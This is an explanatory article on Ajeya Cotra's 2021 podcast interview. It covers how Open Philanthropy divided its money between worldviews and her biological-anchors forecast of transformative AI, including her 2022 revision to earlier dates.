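# Ajeya Cotra's 2021 80,000 Hours interview: worldview diversification, AI timelines and how the forecasts held up

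## The interview and the division of Open Philanthropy's money

Episode 90 of the *80,000 Hours Podcast* is a long interview with Ajeya Cotra about how a foundation that is unsure of its own moral outlook should divide its money, and when artificial intelligence (AI) might transform the world. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that expected to give away billions of dollars. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, was head of research at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers and whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy. Wiblin and his colleague Keiran Harris released the episode, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, on 19 January 2021. They probably recorded it around the start of December 2020, because Wiblin remarks that news of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting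 the shapes of proteins, had come out "on Monday".

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the most cost-effective charities. Its money came mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who meant to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 to reflect its growing work with other donors. Its chief executive reported that it directed over $1 billion that year, more than $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

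By 2018 the foundation was planning a large expansion of its giving and had to decide which causes would receive most of the new money. The decision depended partly on when "transformative AI" would arrive. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation, had put the chance of its arriving by 2036 at 10% or more, and this judgement had helped to make the risks of advanced AI a priority for senior staff. He meant AI with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, defined it numerically as AI that drives the world economy to grow ten times faster than in 2020. The economy then grew by 2–3% a year and doubled in roughly 25 to 30 years; past the threshold it would double every two or three. The foundation could leave the problem to a later generation if such AI was a century away, but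 the case for spending on it now, and for the outlook behind such spending, was much stronger if it was a few decades away.

### Three worldviews

Cotra calls such an outlook a "worldview", meaning a mixture of moral commitments, factual beliefs and working habits that favours one kind of giving. Open Philanthropy took three worldviews seriously.

Longtermists, as she describes them, accept the "total view" in population ethics, on which creating a person with a life worth living is comparable in value to saving a life. A civilisation that spread through space could hold vastly more people than Earth ever will, so longtermists want almost all effort to go into reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Near-termists don't take the argument that far, and they disagree among themselves about animals. The human-centred group works mainly on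 poverty and disease. The animal-inclusive group points out that animals outnumber humans, often live in far worse conditions and cost very little to help.

Cotra says that even if an animal matters only 0.001% as much as a human, animals should receive the vast majority of near-termist effort. *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* (Simnegar, 2023) quotes figures that Karnofsky gave in 2016. By these figures, a good global health charity saves a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages buy the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. At that ratio of 10,000 to 1, the two causes break even when a hen counts for 0.01% of a human, so the figures don't support Cotra's conclusion at 0.001%. They support it by a wide margin at 1% or 10%, weights that she also mentions.

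Cotra thinks the split between longtermists and near-termists is only partly philosophical. Near-termists at the foundation cared about future people in an ordinary way, and they funded Target Malaria, an ambitious attempt to eradicate the disease, partly because later generations would escape it. They resisted letting one chain of argument push aside nearly every goal that people commonly recognise as charity. Some doubted the total view, and others doubted that anyone could do much about existential risk or learn from work whose results never come in. Cotra said the longtermists hoped to excel as utilitarian philosophers and the near-termists as utilitarian economists. The near-termists did far more arithmetic because they had hundreds of possible causes to compare, such as air pollution in India. The longtermists had chosen fields in which perhaps ten people worked, and they spent most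 of their effort persuading others to join.

Several listeners thought this account tied longtermism too closely to the total view. In a thread about the episode that Evelyn opened on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter noted that a person who sees no value in creating extra happy lives can still want to prevent a permanent dystopia. Cotra (2021) accepted the point in *AMA*, a written question-and-answer session that began on the same forum on 1 February. She replied that the total view was one important route to longtermism, but that someone deeply unsure of what to value could also want a safer and wiser civilisation, which would be better placed to work out what to value.

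### Three rules for one budget

In a 2018 update on its priorities, Open Philanthropy said it preferred "worldview diversification", which means putting significant money behind several worldviews. It rejected the alternative of scoring every grant on one scale, such as lives improved per dollar, and funding whatever scored best, because it thought a single scale would in effect put all the money behind a single worldview. Coefficient Giving still says, in the 2016 post that explains the term, that diversification does not imply equal shares. In the 2018 update, the foundation expected to recommend at least half of its capital for longtermist causes and something like 10% for "straightforward charity" of the kind that GiveWell recommends. These figures were provisional, and part of Cotra's job was to look for principles that could justify them.

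Cotra names three ways the foundation can divide its money. It can divide by credence, giving each worldview a share equal to its probability of being right. It can divide by stakes, multiplying each worldview's probability by the amount of good achievable according to that worldview, and backing the one with the largest product. Or it can divide by what she calls a fairness agreement.

As an invented example, suppose that the foundation has $300 million to divide, with 40% credence in the human-centred worldview and 30% in each of the animal-inclusive and longtermist ones. Suppose also that a million dollars achieves 1 unit of good if the human-centred worldview is right, 100 units if the animal-inclusive one is, and a million units if the longtermist one is. Dividing the money by credence gives $120 million, $90 million and $90 million. Dividing it by stakes means multiplying each credence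 by the good achieved, which gives 0.4, 30 and 300,000 units per million dollars, so all the money goes to longtermism. That would be true even if the credence in longtermism were 1%, because its expected good would still be 10,000 units per million dollars, and neither of the other worldviews could exceed 100.

The fairness agreement starts from equal shares of $100 million each. Cotra asks us to picture the worldviews as people who receive their shares before they know any relevant facts about the world, and who may strike bargains. Suppose two worldviews each think their opportunities are equally likely to be rich, yielding 3 units of their own kind of good per million dollars, or poor, yielding 1. Without a bargain, each expects 200 units. They could agree that if one has rich opportunities and the other poor, the one with poor opportunities gives the other $50 million. Each then faces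 four equally likely outcomes, worth 300, 450, 50 and 100 units, and the average rises to 225. Both are better off in advance, and they can reach this agreement without comparing the value of hens, humans and the survival of civilisation.

Suppose the parties then learn that helping animals is surprisingly cheap, helping people is harder than expected, and existential risk is about as tractable as everyone supposed. In that case, the human-centred party pays the animal-inclusive one $50 million.

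| Rule | Human-centred | Animal-inclusive | Longtermist |
|---|---|---|---|
| By credence | $120 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| By stakes | 0 | 0 | $300 million |
| By fairness agreement | $50 million | $150 million | $100 million |

Cotra gives a more extreme example, in which the worst existential threat turns out to be asteroids, with a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone. It would then seem unfair for longtermists to keep a third of the money, since they would have traded it away beforehand for a larger share in worlds where the risk was higher. She treats Karnofsky's related "outlier opportunities principle" as an easy version of the same idea. Under that principle, the foundation should make a grant when it looks far better than anything a worldview has offered before.

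Cotra wanted a mixture of all three rules and suggested that perhaps a quarter of the money should follow fairness agreements. A quarter of the invented budget is $75 million, of which $12.5 million would change hands.

### Surprising compared with what?

The share is so small because the bargain depends on what the parties expected, and no one knows which expectations to use. Someone reasoning at the start of the Industrial Revolution, for example, might have predicted a different number of animals in factory farms from someone reasoning today. Cotra considers placing the bargain in the 1800s, when organised philanthropy began. Much of the money for global poverty might then have been spent in the mid-twentieth century, leaving more for animals and existential risk now. She prefers a more modest version, which starts from what the staff of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy believed around 2010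 and gives more to causes that have surprised them since, for example because chickens proved easy to help. Wiblin objects that the opinions of a few employees in 2010 are an arbitrary baseline, and Cotra does not really dispute this.

The problem gets worse if the argument starts further back, at the beginning of the universe. A longtermist then would not know how much matter and energy the universe contained, and would care about each possible universe in proportion to its size. Cotra argues that this person would trade nearly all their influence in the smaller universes for influence in the largest. Our universe, though it looks vast, would probably be one of the small ones. She lets this argument reduce the longtermist share somewhat, but not to zero.

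A participant in her question session asked whether the argument works only if the expected size of the universe is infinite, and Cotra agreed that it does. This condition fails if the probability of a universe of size *n* falls in proportion to 1/*n*³. The average size is then finite, and universes below some limit contain nearly all the expected value, so a longtermist would lose a great deal by trading them away. The condition holds if the probability falls only as 1/*n*², because the average is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without end, and the universes above any limit outweigh all those below it. The questioner also suggested dividing the value of a universe by the number of civilisations competing to shape it. Cotra was not persuaded, since each civilisation might still have unlimited influence, for instance through acausal trade, a kind of cooperation between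 parties who cannot communicate.

Other listeners could not follow the idea, and one asked for something to read. Cotra had no reference for fairness agreements themselves but pointed to "variance normalisation", a method from the philosophy of moral uncertainty that rescales rival theories so that each has the same spread of values across the available options. The two methods are similar in that neither favours a theory merely because its numbers are large.

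Neither method determines which worldviews to include. Wiblin imagines a worldview on which helping even one person is a triumph, so that by its own standards it would always be doing very well. Cotra answers that the choice of worldviews requires a separate judgement, made beforehand. Open Philanthropy included only worldviews that were impartial and sensitive to scale, which excluded "charity starts at home". Cotra was personally tempted to add economic growth as a fourth.

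### The train to crazy town

Cotra gives a reason not to commit fully to longtermism, even if it has so much more at stake. She compares following a philosophical argument to riding a train to "crazy town". Near-termists get off before the stop at which existential risk is all that matters, while longtermists stay on. When Cotra followed the argument past that stop, she found that it led to further conclusions.

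Her research had begun with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "astronomical waste" argument, which bases the case for longtermism on a huge and secure civilisation in space. The foundation was not convinced by a case based on a long future on Earth alone, because if the danger of catastrophe never subsides, reducing it today matters much less to later generations. Cotra concluded that space settlement by human bodies was hard to defend, while settlement by computers running uploaded minds or AI needed fewer assumptions. Doubts about space travel might at most halve the estimated value of the future, but two philosophical arguments could reduce it by far more.

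She explains the first, the doomsday argument, with boxes. God tosses a fair coin to decide whether to make 10 boxes or 10 billion, numbers them and puts one person in each. You wake up, step outside and see that your box is number three. The chance of getting that number was one in 10 if there are 10 boxes and one in 10 billion if there are 10 billion. The number therefore favours 10 boxes by a billion to one, and since the coin was fair, those are also the odds that there are only 10. Humanity's position looks similar. Wiblin puts the number of people who have lived so far at about 100 billion. A randomly chosen person would have a one in 10 chance of being among them if there will be a trillion people in all, and a one in 10,000 chance if there will be 1,000 trillion. Being this early therefore counts as evidence, by 1,000 to one, for the smaller future over the larger.

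This reasoning uses the "self-sampling assumption", under which you treat yourself as a random draw from the people who exist, so the odds on the coin are still 50–50 before you look at the number. The rival "self-indication assumption" counts your existence as evidence for a populous world. The large world has a billion times as many people, so you start at a billion to one in its favour, and seeing the number three brings the odds back to even.

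The self-indication assumption, which produces this cancellation, would also let a philosopher conclude that the universe is infinite without consulting any physics, or become certain that it is full of copies of Rob Wiblin talking to Ajeya Cotra. Cotra still leans towards the assumption, and admits that this is partly because it leads to a normal conclusion. When a questioner suggested that these oddities came from infinity rather than from the assumption, Cotra agreed that self-indication was somewhat less suspicious than its rival but thought that most of the weirdness would remain in a large enough finite world.

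The simulation argument limits how much more protecting the future can matter than helping people now, even if the future is enormous. Suppose the future is worth *R* times the present, and its inhabitants spend a fraction *f* of their resources on simulating times like ours. There are then about *f* × *R* simulated presents for each real one. Someone who works to protect the future succeeds only in the real present, but someone who helps the people nearby does so in the simulated ones too. Protecting the future is therefore worth at most *R* ÷ (*f* × *R*), or 1/*f*, times as much as helping people now. If simulations take 0.1% of resources, the limit is 1,000 times.

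In Cotra's view, the problem remains even for someone who thinks simulations are unlikely. Someone who expected 10⁴⁰ future people and gave simulation a one in 10 million chance would have to cut the ratio from 10⁴⁰ to 10 million. That step implicitly relies on self-indication, the assumption that worlds with more people like us are more probable for that reason. Without it, so small a chance would leave the 10⁴⁰ almost unchanged.

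Even a ratio of 1,000 would leave longtermism ahead, and Cotra did not derive a new budget from this work. She abandoned the project before it was ready to publish. In February she still called the simulation argument "pretty fishy" but admitted that she could not write down a simple flaw in it. The project made her less confident in the astronomical waste argument, to which she had been most committed before she started. She still expected to devote most of her energy to existential risk, but she had found a point past which she too would not follow the reasoning, and she had more sympathy for people who had stopped one step earlier.

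She also had a practical reason for dividing the money. Open Philanthropy was a bet on careful, large-scale giving in general, and that bet could look like a failure if all the money went to causes whose results nobody may live to see.

### Buckets, critics and current practice

By the time of the interview, the foundation was already moving away from the three-way scheme. Cotra describes 10 or 20 "buckets" of giving, each with an estimate of good done per dollar in its own units, such as years of healthy life. Staff would then debate how quickly a bucket shows results, how easily its supporters could deceive themselves, and how speculative it feels, all of which are hard to measure. Expanding vaccine production does well on all three. Paying untested newcomers to train for AI safety research does worse, so it needs a higher estimate in its own units to justify funding.

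*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere 2023) argues that giving each bucket a fixed yearly budget can miss chances to do more good in all of them. For example, another million dollars for animals might buy 5 units of good this year, while the least effective million in the health budget buys 3. Next year, the least effective million for animals might buy only 2, while another million for health would buy 6. Moving a million from health to animals this year and back again next year would yield 3 more units of good for each cause, but fixed budgets rule this out. Sempere allows that trading between worldviews could fix the problem, but would prefer the foundation to estimate the causes' relative values and keep to those estimates.

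In the comments under Sempere's post, a defender of buckets replied that a funder with a single worldview and a fixed annual budget has the same problem, and can fix it by saving and borrowing across years. Loans between worldviews are riskier. If believers in AI risk grow more alarmed every year, they will borrow more every year and may never repay, and the buckets exist so that animal welfare still gets funded in case those believers are wrong. This is a good reason to limit trade, but a weaker reason to refuse a swap that both sides can verify.

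Simnegar objected to the shares themselves, because research that Open Philanthropy had funded implied that campaigns against cages were on average about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, yet animals had received an average of only 17% of the foundation's near-termist money. Oehlsen, who led the foundation's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, replied that it had more work to do on the question. Oehlsen later said that the foundation was unsure whether it should even try to equalise returns between animal and human causes.

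*Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's statement of its current approach, rejects a common scale for comparing worldviews. It lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, animal-inclusive giving, and scientific and technological progress, the last of which is close to the candidate that had tempted Cotra. Coefficient Giving generally divides money according to how credible each worldview seems overall, which is essentially the first of Cotra's three rules, but says it has no precise formula. It also argues that returns diminish within each worldview, so spreading money can do more good in total. Cotra had thought this a weak argument for dividing money between longtermism and the other worldviews, because a longtermist who believes the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present would rather save the next dollar than spend it on people alive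 today. Coefficient Giving avoids this problem by denying that the worldviews share a unit for such a comparison, a position it calls controversial. It accepts that it will therefore "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". Sempere's objection still applies, since a swap that produces more of both goods is an improvement by either standard.

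## The biological anchors model as Cotra explained it

Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was based on conversations with technical advisers. When Open Philanthropy began planning its larger budget, it wanted a case that its own staff could examine, and Cotra set out to build one. She told Daniel Filan in a May 2021 podcast interview that if she had found no plausible route to such AI within 30 years, the foundation would have talked much less about AI and put more into slow work such as teaching high school students.

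Cotra started from a method that the roboticist Hans Moravec used in the 1990s. He estimated the human brain's computing power and extended the trend in hardware prices to predict human-level AI for about 2020, when a machine that powerful would cost around $1,000. Cotra told Wiblin that he was right about the machines. But a computer as powerful as a brain also needs the right program, and Moravec left out the computation needed to find it. Evolution took a vast number of animal lifetimes to produce the human mind. In 2015 and 2016, two of the foundation's advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, thought about how to include the computation for the search for a program, and Cotra's model grew out of their discussions.

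The search here is training, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model does a task well. Cotra asks when a project could afford to train one model that would transform the economy if people used copies of it everywhere. Her estimate has four inputs: the computation needed to train that model with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that need, the price of computation, and the amount a project would spend. Spending divided by price gives the computation a project can afford in a given year. Cotra treats the probability that this is enough to train the model as the probability of transformative AI by that year.

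### The size of the model

Cotra counts computation in FLOP, or floating point operations, which are single pieces of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. For the brain, she relied on her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, who concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would probably be enough to do what a brain does, with a central estimate of 10¹⁵. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse fires about once a second, and for his central estimate Carlsmith counted each firing as 1 to 10 FLOP.

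Many people object that the brain must be doing more computation than this, perhaps inside the neurons. But synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so activity inside a neuron would account for most of the total only if it required more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse. Carlsmith looked for places where the brain might be doing extra computation and found most of them implausible.

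Cotra then raised the figure tenfold, to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, because human designs still tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. She compared cameras with eyes and solar panels with leaves. Wiblin objected that such comparisons could give any answer, since a truck lifts far more than an arm does. Cotra replied that the fair comparisons are those in which engineering and natural selection both favoured the same benefit and energy use counted against both designs, and that natural selection never strongly favoured heavy lifting. The adjustment is still a judgement, and she admitted to Filan that someone could have run nearly the same argument in 1960 and reached the same figure for the brain, although the algorithms of 1960 were much worse. She made her range wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would change little.

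### The cost of training it

Cotra (2020) derives the training requirement in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She gives the model about one parameter for every 30 FLOP per second, in line with existing neural networks. The model therefore has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A larger model needs more data to set its parameters, but experiments with language models suggested that the amount of data needed grows a little more slowly than the model, so that doubling the model's size requires about 1.7 times as many data points.

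It is hard to define a data point. GPT-3 got feedback after each word it predicted in training, while AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft, got feedback only at the end of a game. Partly for this reason, the two cost roughly the same to train, even though AlphaStar is about 3,000 times smaller. Cotra calls the amount of experience behind each useful piece of feedback the "effective horizon length". She measures it in seconds at human speed, though a computer may process that experience much faster.

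The training cost is a product of three numbers:

*Training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points*

For a model with *P* parameters, Cotra's central estimate of the number of data points is 1,700 × *P*⁰·⁸.

Her example is a model that learns to play unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She supposes it needs to be somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per second. The formula then gives about 65 billion data points. A person takes hours to learn a new game, so she sets the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Multiplying 10¹¹ by 3,600 and by 65 billion gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020, the run would cost about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it. If the model could get useful feedback every second, the same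 run would cost about $65,000.

Cotra worried that training might require long horizons because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Ordinary training is nowhere near that efficient. GPT-3 had trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. Evolution produced efficient learners by testing each design over a lifetime of months or years, so training a model to learn that well might require trials of similar length.

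She also listed ways around this. People could reward a model immediately for behaviour that has later benefits, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A long decision could consist of short reasoning steps that a model could learn separately. Some long-term skills might be simple enough to need few examples. OpenAI's system for the game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes.

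Small differences in these assumptions have large effects. If 80% of the data points last one second, 80% of the rest last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds (32 years), the average is 15 minutes. If the share is 20% instead of 80%, the average is 4.4 years. Nobody had studied the question directly, and Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She told Filan that she would change her mind if a model mastered hour-long puzzles, with no feedback until the end, using much less computation than an hour-long horizon implies.

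### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra split the possible horizons into three ranges, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about one year. Each range gives a "neural network anchor", an estimate for a model somewhat larger than the brain with a horizon in that range. She added three anchors based on other biological quantities.

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what AlphaStar's training used. Cotra raised the estimate a thousandfold because models need far more data than people and babies are born with a head start from evolution.

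At the other extreme, the evolution anchor is the computation done by all the nervous systems that led to humans. Cotra assumed the typical ancestor was something like a nematode worm, performing 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at a time. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, they would have performed 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

The genome anchor assumes a long horizon but only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact. If they could, the model that learns new video games would have cost less than $3 million, and someone would probably have built it.

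| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

The medians come from sampling whole ranges of values, so they differ somewhat from the formula's results for the central values alone. Some summaries, such as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, count fewer than six anchors because they treat the three neural network anchors as versions of one.

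The weights are Cotra's judgements, and most of her critics objected to them. She regarded the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default because it extends existing methods to a larger model and allows for no shortcuts. She gave an 80% chance that this much computation or less would be enough. She gave the medium-horizon anchor the largest weight because she expected shortcuts to reduce year-long trials to hours or days. When she weighted all six anchors equally as a check, the median date hardly moved, but the probabilities for the next five or ten years changed a good deal.

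Those near-term chances also depend on an argument about markets. Cotra reasoned that if a $1 million training run could produce a transformative model, some company would already have done it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, roughly what AlphaStar had used, and gave less weight to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁷ to the 10²⁸ in the table. People who expected transformative AI within five years complained that she was dismissing their view in advance, and she told Filan that she "sort of" was. She thought her forecast date would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten, without this argument and her related expectation of gradual progress.

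### Better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets

Cotra used two sources for algorithmic progress. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) suggested that the computation needed for a given result halved every one to two and a half years. OpenAI found in 2020 that the computation needed to match the best image-recognition system of 2012 had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can practise on an existing benchmark but not on a transformative model that nobody can yet afford to train. She used a halving time of two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, three years for the short-horizon anchor and three and a half for the lifetime anchor. She also capped the total improvement for each anchor, with caps ranging from 100-fold for the lifetime anchor to 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

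Hardware prices had once halved every one to two years, in line with Moore's Law, but more recently halving had taken three or four. Cotra chose a figure in between, two and a half years. Computation had become roughly 10¹² times cheaper over about the previous 70 years, and she assumed it would become another million times cheaper by the end of the century.

GPT-3 and AlphaStar had each used $1 million to $10 million of computation. Cotra expected spending on the largest training runs to keep rising very fast for a few years, until a run cost $1 billion to $10 billion. After that, investors would want to see returns, so she projected that spending would double every two to two and a half years until it reached 1% of GDP in about 2050. Her precedent was national megaprojects, which typically cost a couple of per cent of GDP over three to five years. Some readers found a trillion-dollar training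 run absurd, while others thought transformative AI would be worth far more.

She tried some alternative assumptions on her spreadsheet while talking to Filan. Raising the amount projects were willing to spend at the outset from $1 billion to $100 billion increased the chance of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. Removing algorithmic progress lowered the chance of it arriving by 2036 from about 20% to 12%.

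### The forecast

In the interview with Wiblin, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at 12–15% by 2036 and 70–80% by the end of the century, with a median of about 2055. This was consistent with Karnofsky's "at least 10%". Before the project she had guessed 20% or 25%, so the work moved her towards later dates, but it also made the prospect feel more real to her. She had thought of transformative AI as a sudden event that might or might not happen, like a pandemic. She now pictured it as a tide coming in, with a great deal changing before the final date.

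*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's spreadsheets gave an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036 on her best-guess settings, 2% on her conservative ones and 45% on her aggressive ones. She trusted the median more than the probabilities at either end of the range, although Open Philanthropy's decisions depended mostly on the early dates.

Cotra's estimates of the computation required span about 20 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, yet most of the probability for when transformative AI arrives falls within a single century, because three trends multiply together. Over ten years, computation becomes 16 times cheaper if its price halves every two and a half years, and spending grows 16 times if it doubles at the same rate. If the computation required halves every two years, it falls by a factor of 32. The combined factor is about 8,000, so someone who thinks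 training needs 8,000 times as much computation as Cotra estimates should expect transformative AI only about ten years later. At that pace, 20 orders of magnitude take about 50 years. Her limits on hardware and algorithmic progress slow the pace later, but the early surge in spending covers three orders of magnitude in a few years.

The model works only if the true requirement lies within its range. Cotra put the chance of that at 90% for 2020 algorithms, rising to 97% by 2100. She told Filan that for someone who put it at 10%, the model could never give more than a 10% chance of transformative AI this century.

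### Where Cotra thought she could be wrong

When asked how the report was most likely to fail, Cotra said there was more room for error on the side of AI being much further off. She said she might be wrong by a factor of two in the other direction, which would be frightening, but she had already given early dates a substantial probability. Sceptics think 2020 algorithms might need an astronomical amount of computation, unrelated to anything in biology. Cotra would not put more than 50% on this, because experts have no experience of what they could do with 10¹⁵ times as much computation and their intuitions about it deserve little trust. Her argument is a good answer to someone who is sure the method fails, but it doesn't show that the chance of failure is only 10%. Cotra accepted in the report that 25% would also be defensible.

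Cotra gave a full probability distribution only for the computation requirement. For algorithms, hardware and spending she used single forecasts, each with a conservative and an aggressive version, and she said it would have been more proper to model the uncertainty there too. She considered algorithmic progress the least understood of the three, and told Filan that she had "basically made up" the limits on it. She had not studied the physical limits of computing either, and for future hardware she assumed half as much progress as before, measured in orders of magnitude.

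She blamed some of this on what she called "defensive writing". The computation requirement mattered most but was the hardest part to defend, so she kept drifting towards hardware, where she could say things that "didn't sound stupid". Because she knew machine learning experts would read the report, she wrote ten pages of sound introductory theory, although far more depended on the horizon length, which no textbook covered. She eventually decided that her job was to build a clear model that other people could put their own numbers into. When she released the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its estimates were "very much in flux".

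The model also assumes that transformative AI arrives as soon as training it becomes affordable. Cotra pointed out to Filan that it could come sooner if several specialised models together did the work of one general model. It could come later if developers had the computation but lacked suitable data or environments for training.

Cotra had written for academics who doubted that powerful AI could come soon, and she had reached preliminary conclusions by early 2020. Then OpenAI released GPT-3, and she saw people on Twitter cut their estimates for human-level AI from at least 50 years to ten. By the time she published, some of the readers she had hoped to persuade were telling her that her dates were too late.

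## How Cotra revised her timelines after 2021

On 2 August 2022 Cotra updated her forecast in a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers write. She now expected transformative AI about ten years sooner than she had when she did most of the work on her report, between May 2019 and July 2020.

| | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 8% | 15% |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
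| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |

The 8% comes directly from her 2020 model, and the other figures are her own rounded beliefs. Her spreadsheet gave a median of 2053, and she had given Wiblin a figure of about 2055. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader asked for the title to include the 15% chance by 2030 as well, in case people concluded that nothing would happen before 2040.

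Cotra checked her revised 2036 forecast by converting the probabilities to odds. Raising the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% triples the odds, from about 0.18 to about 0.54. That change is justified only if what she had learned since 2020 was three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not. For 2050, the odds rose only from 1 to 1.5. She had learned of new events and new arguments, and the arguments accounted for most of the change.

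### Why she expected it sooner

In 2020 Cotra imagined that a transformative model would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research and engineering. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that sped up their work tenfold from the start would cut that to one year.

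This lowered two of her inputs, model size and effective horizon, which is how much experience a model needs for each piece of useful feedback. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. AI research also seemed easier to learn with a short horizon. Models can learn from a great deal of code, and a program shows much of the reasoning behind it, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that produced it. An automated researcher could also try many small changes to a model's design and keep the ones that work.

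One commenter doubted that human labour was holding AI research back, because the surprising results of the time, on tests of competition mathematics and general academic knowledge, came from fairly simple methods and enormous amounts of computation. If computation is the bottleneck, ten times as much research labour will not make progress ten times faster, so the ten years in the example will not shrink to just one. Another commenter accepted that a machine could find small improvements, but doubted that these would add up to the new kinds of learning algorithm that automating all of science might require.

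Cotra also changed her mind about whether a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, a possibility that had made long horizons seem necessary. She now thought that coding models could speed up AI research without learning efficiently, and that efficient learners could come later. She had seen little evidence that efficient learning had become easy to achieve. EfficientZero, a system that learned video games from a couple of hours of play, spent that time discovering facts that she thought a person would grasp in 15 to 60 seconds, such as that the paddle moves left and right. A commenter found this comparison unfair because the person has years of experience with moving objects.

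She therefore added an anchor called "GPT-N", for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Her short-horizon anchor had ranged from one second to about 1,000 seconds, with a middle value of 32 seconds. A language model gets feedback about once a second at human reading speed, so training a model of a given size took about 32 times less compute under the new anchor than at that middle value. Developers could train the model further by rewarding it for good results, as long as this took far less data than the original training.

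Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She based her price on a chip that was about to be replaced by one offering roughly 2.5 times as much computation per dollar, and on public rental prices about 2.5 times what large companies paid. She also assumed that training used a third of a chip's capacity, when half was becoming achievable, which adds a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, the three factors come to about 9.4. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, a 9.4-fold improvement takes about eight years. The correction shifts the forecast by much less, because spending grows and algorithms improve at the same time. If cheaper computation, higher spending and better algorithms together make training 8,000 times more affordable in a decade, a 9.4-fold improvement takes about two and a half years, and the 32-fold saving from the GPT-N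 anchor takes about four.

Cotra's report had extended the trends in hardware, algorithms and spending separately. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had advised her, suggested modeling how the trends affect one another, and her colleague Tom Davidson worked out how to do it. Profitable AI products attract investment, which pays for more research into chips and algorithms. AI that automates part of that research adds more research effort than hiring could. All three trends could then speed up before anyone builds a transformative model.

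Recent progress in AI had a smaller effect on her forecast. Models had kept improving as they grew, but she had already given this an 80% chance. Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted. Her method was little help in predicting those scores because it compared models with brains, not with one another. To illustrate the difficulty, she asked "How good at coding would a mouse be" if people had bred mice for millennia to write code.

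### What made her hesitate

Cotra's report had assumed that the data a model needs grows more slowly than the model. In 2022, DeepMind's work on the language model Chinchilla suggested that it is most efficient to increase both at the same rate. A model 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, roughly what Cotra had assumed, would need about 380 times as much data as GPT-3 under the old rule and 1,700 times as much under the new one. Cotra counted this as a reason to expect transformative AI later.

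Some commenters thought the new rule should shorten timelines instead. Developers could still train models by the old rule, so discovering a more efficient one could only help them. The disagreement depends on what the forecast holds fixed. If a transformative model has to be the size of a brain, training it efficiently takes more data than Cotra had thought, but developers can use the new rule to save computation if the model only has to reach a certain level of performance. One commenter argued that the second assumption was more realistic, because a brain cannot get more data without living longer or processing its experience faster, so evolution may have made brains larger than an artificial model needs to be. This is a good objection to fixing the model's size, though another commenter replied that larger models learn more from the same data, which may matter for a system that has to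 learn new things.

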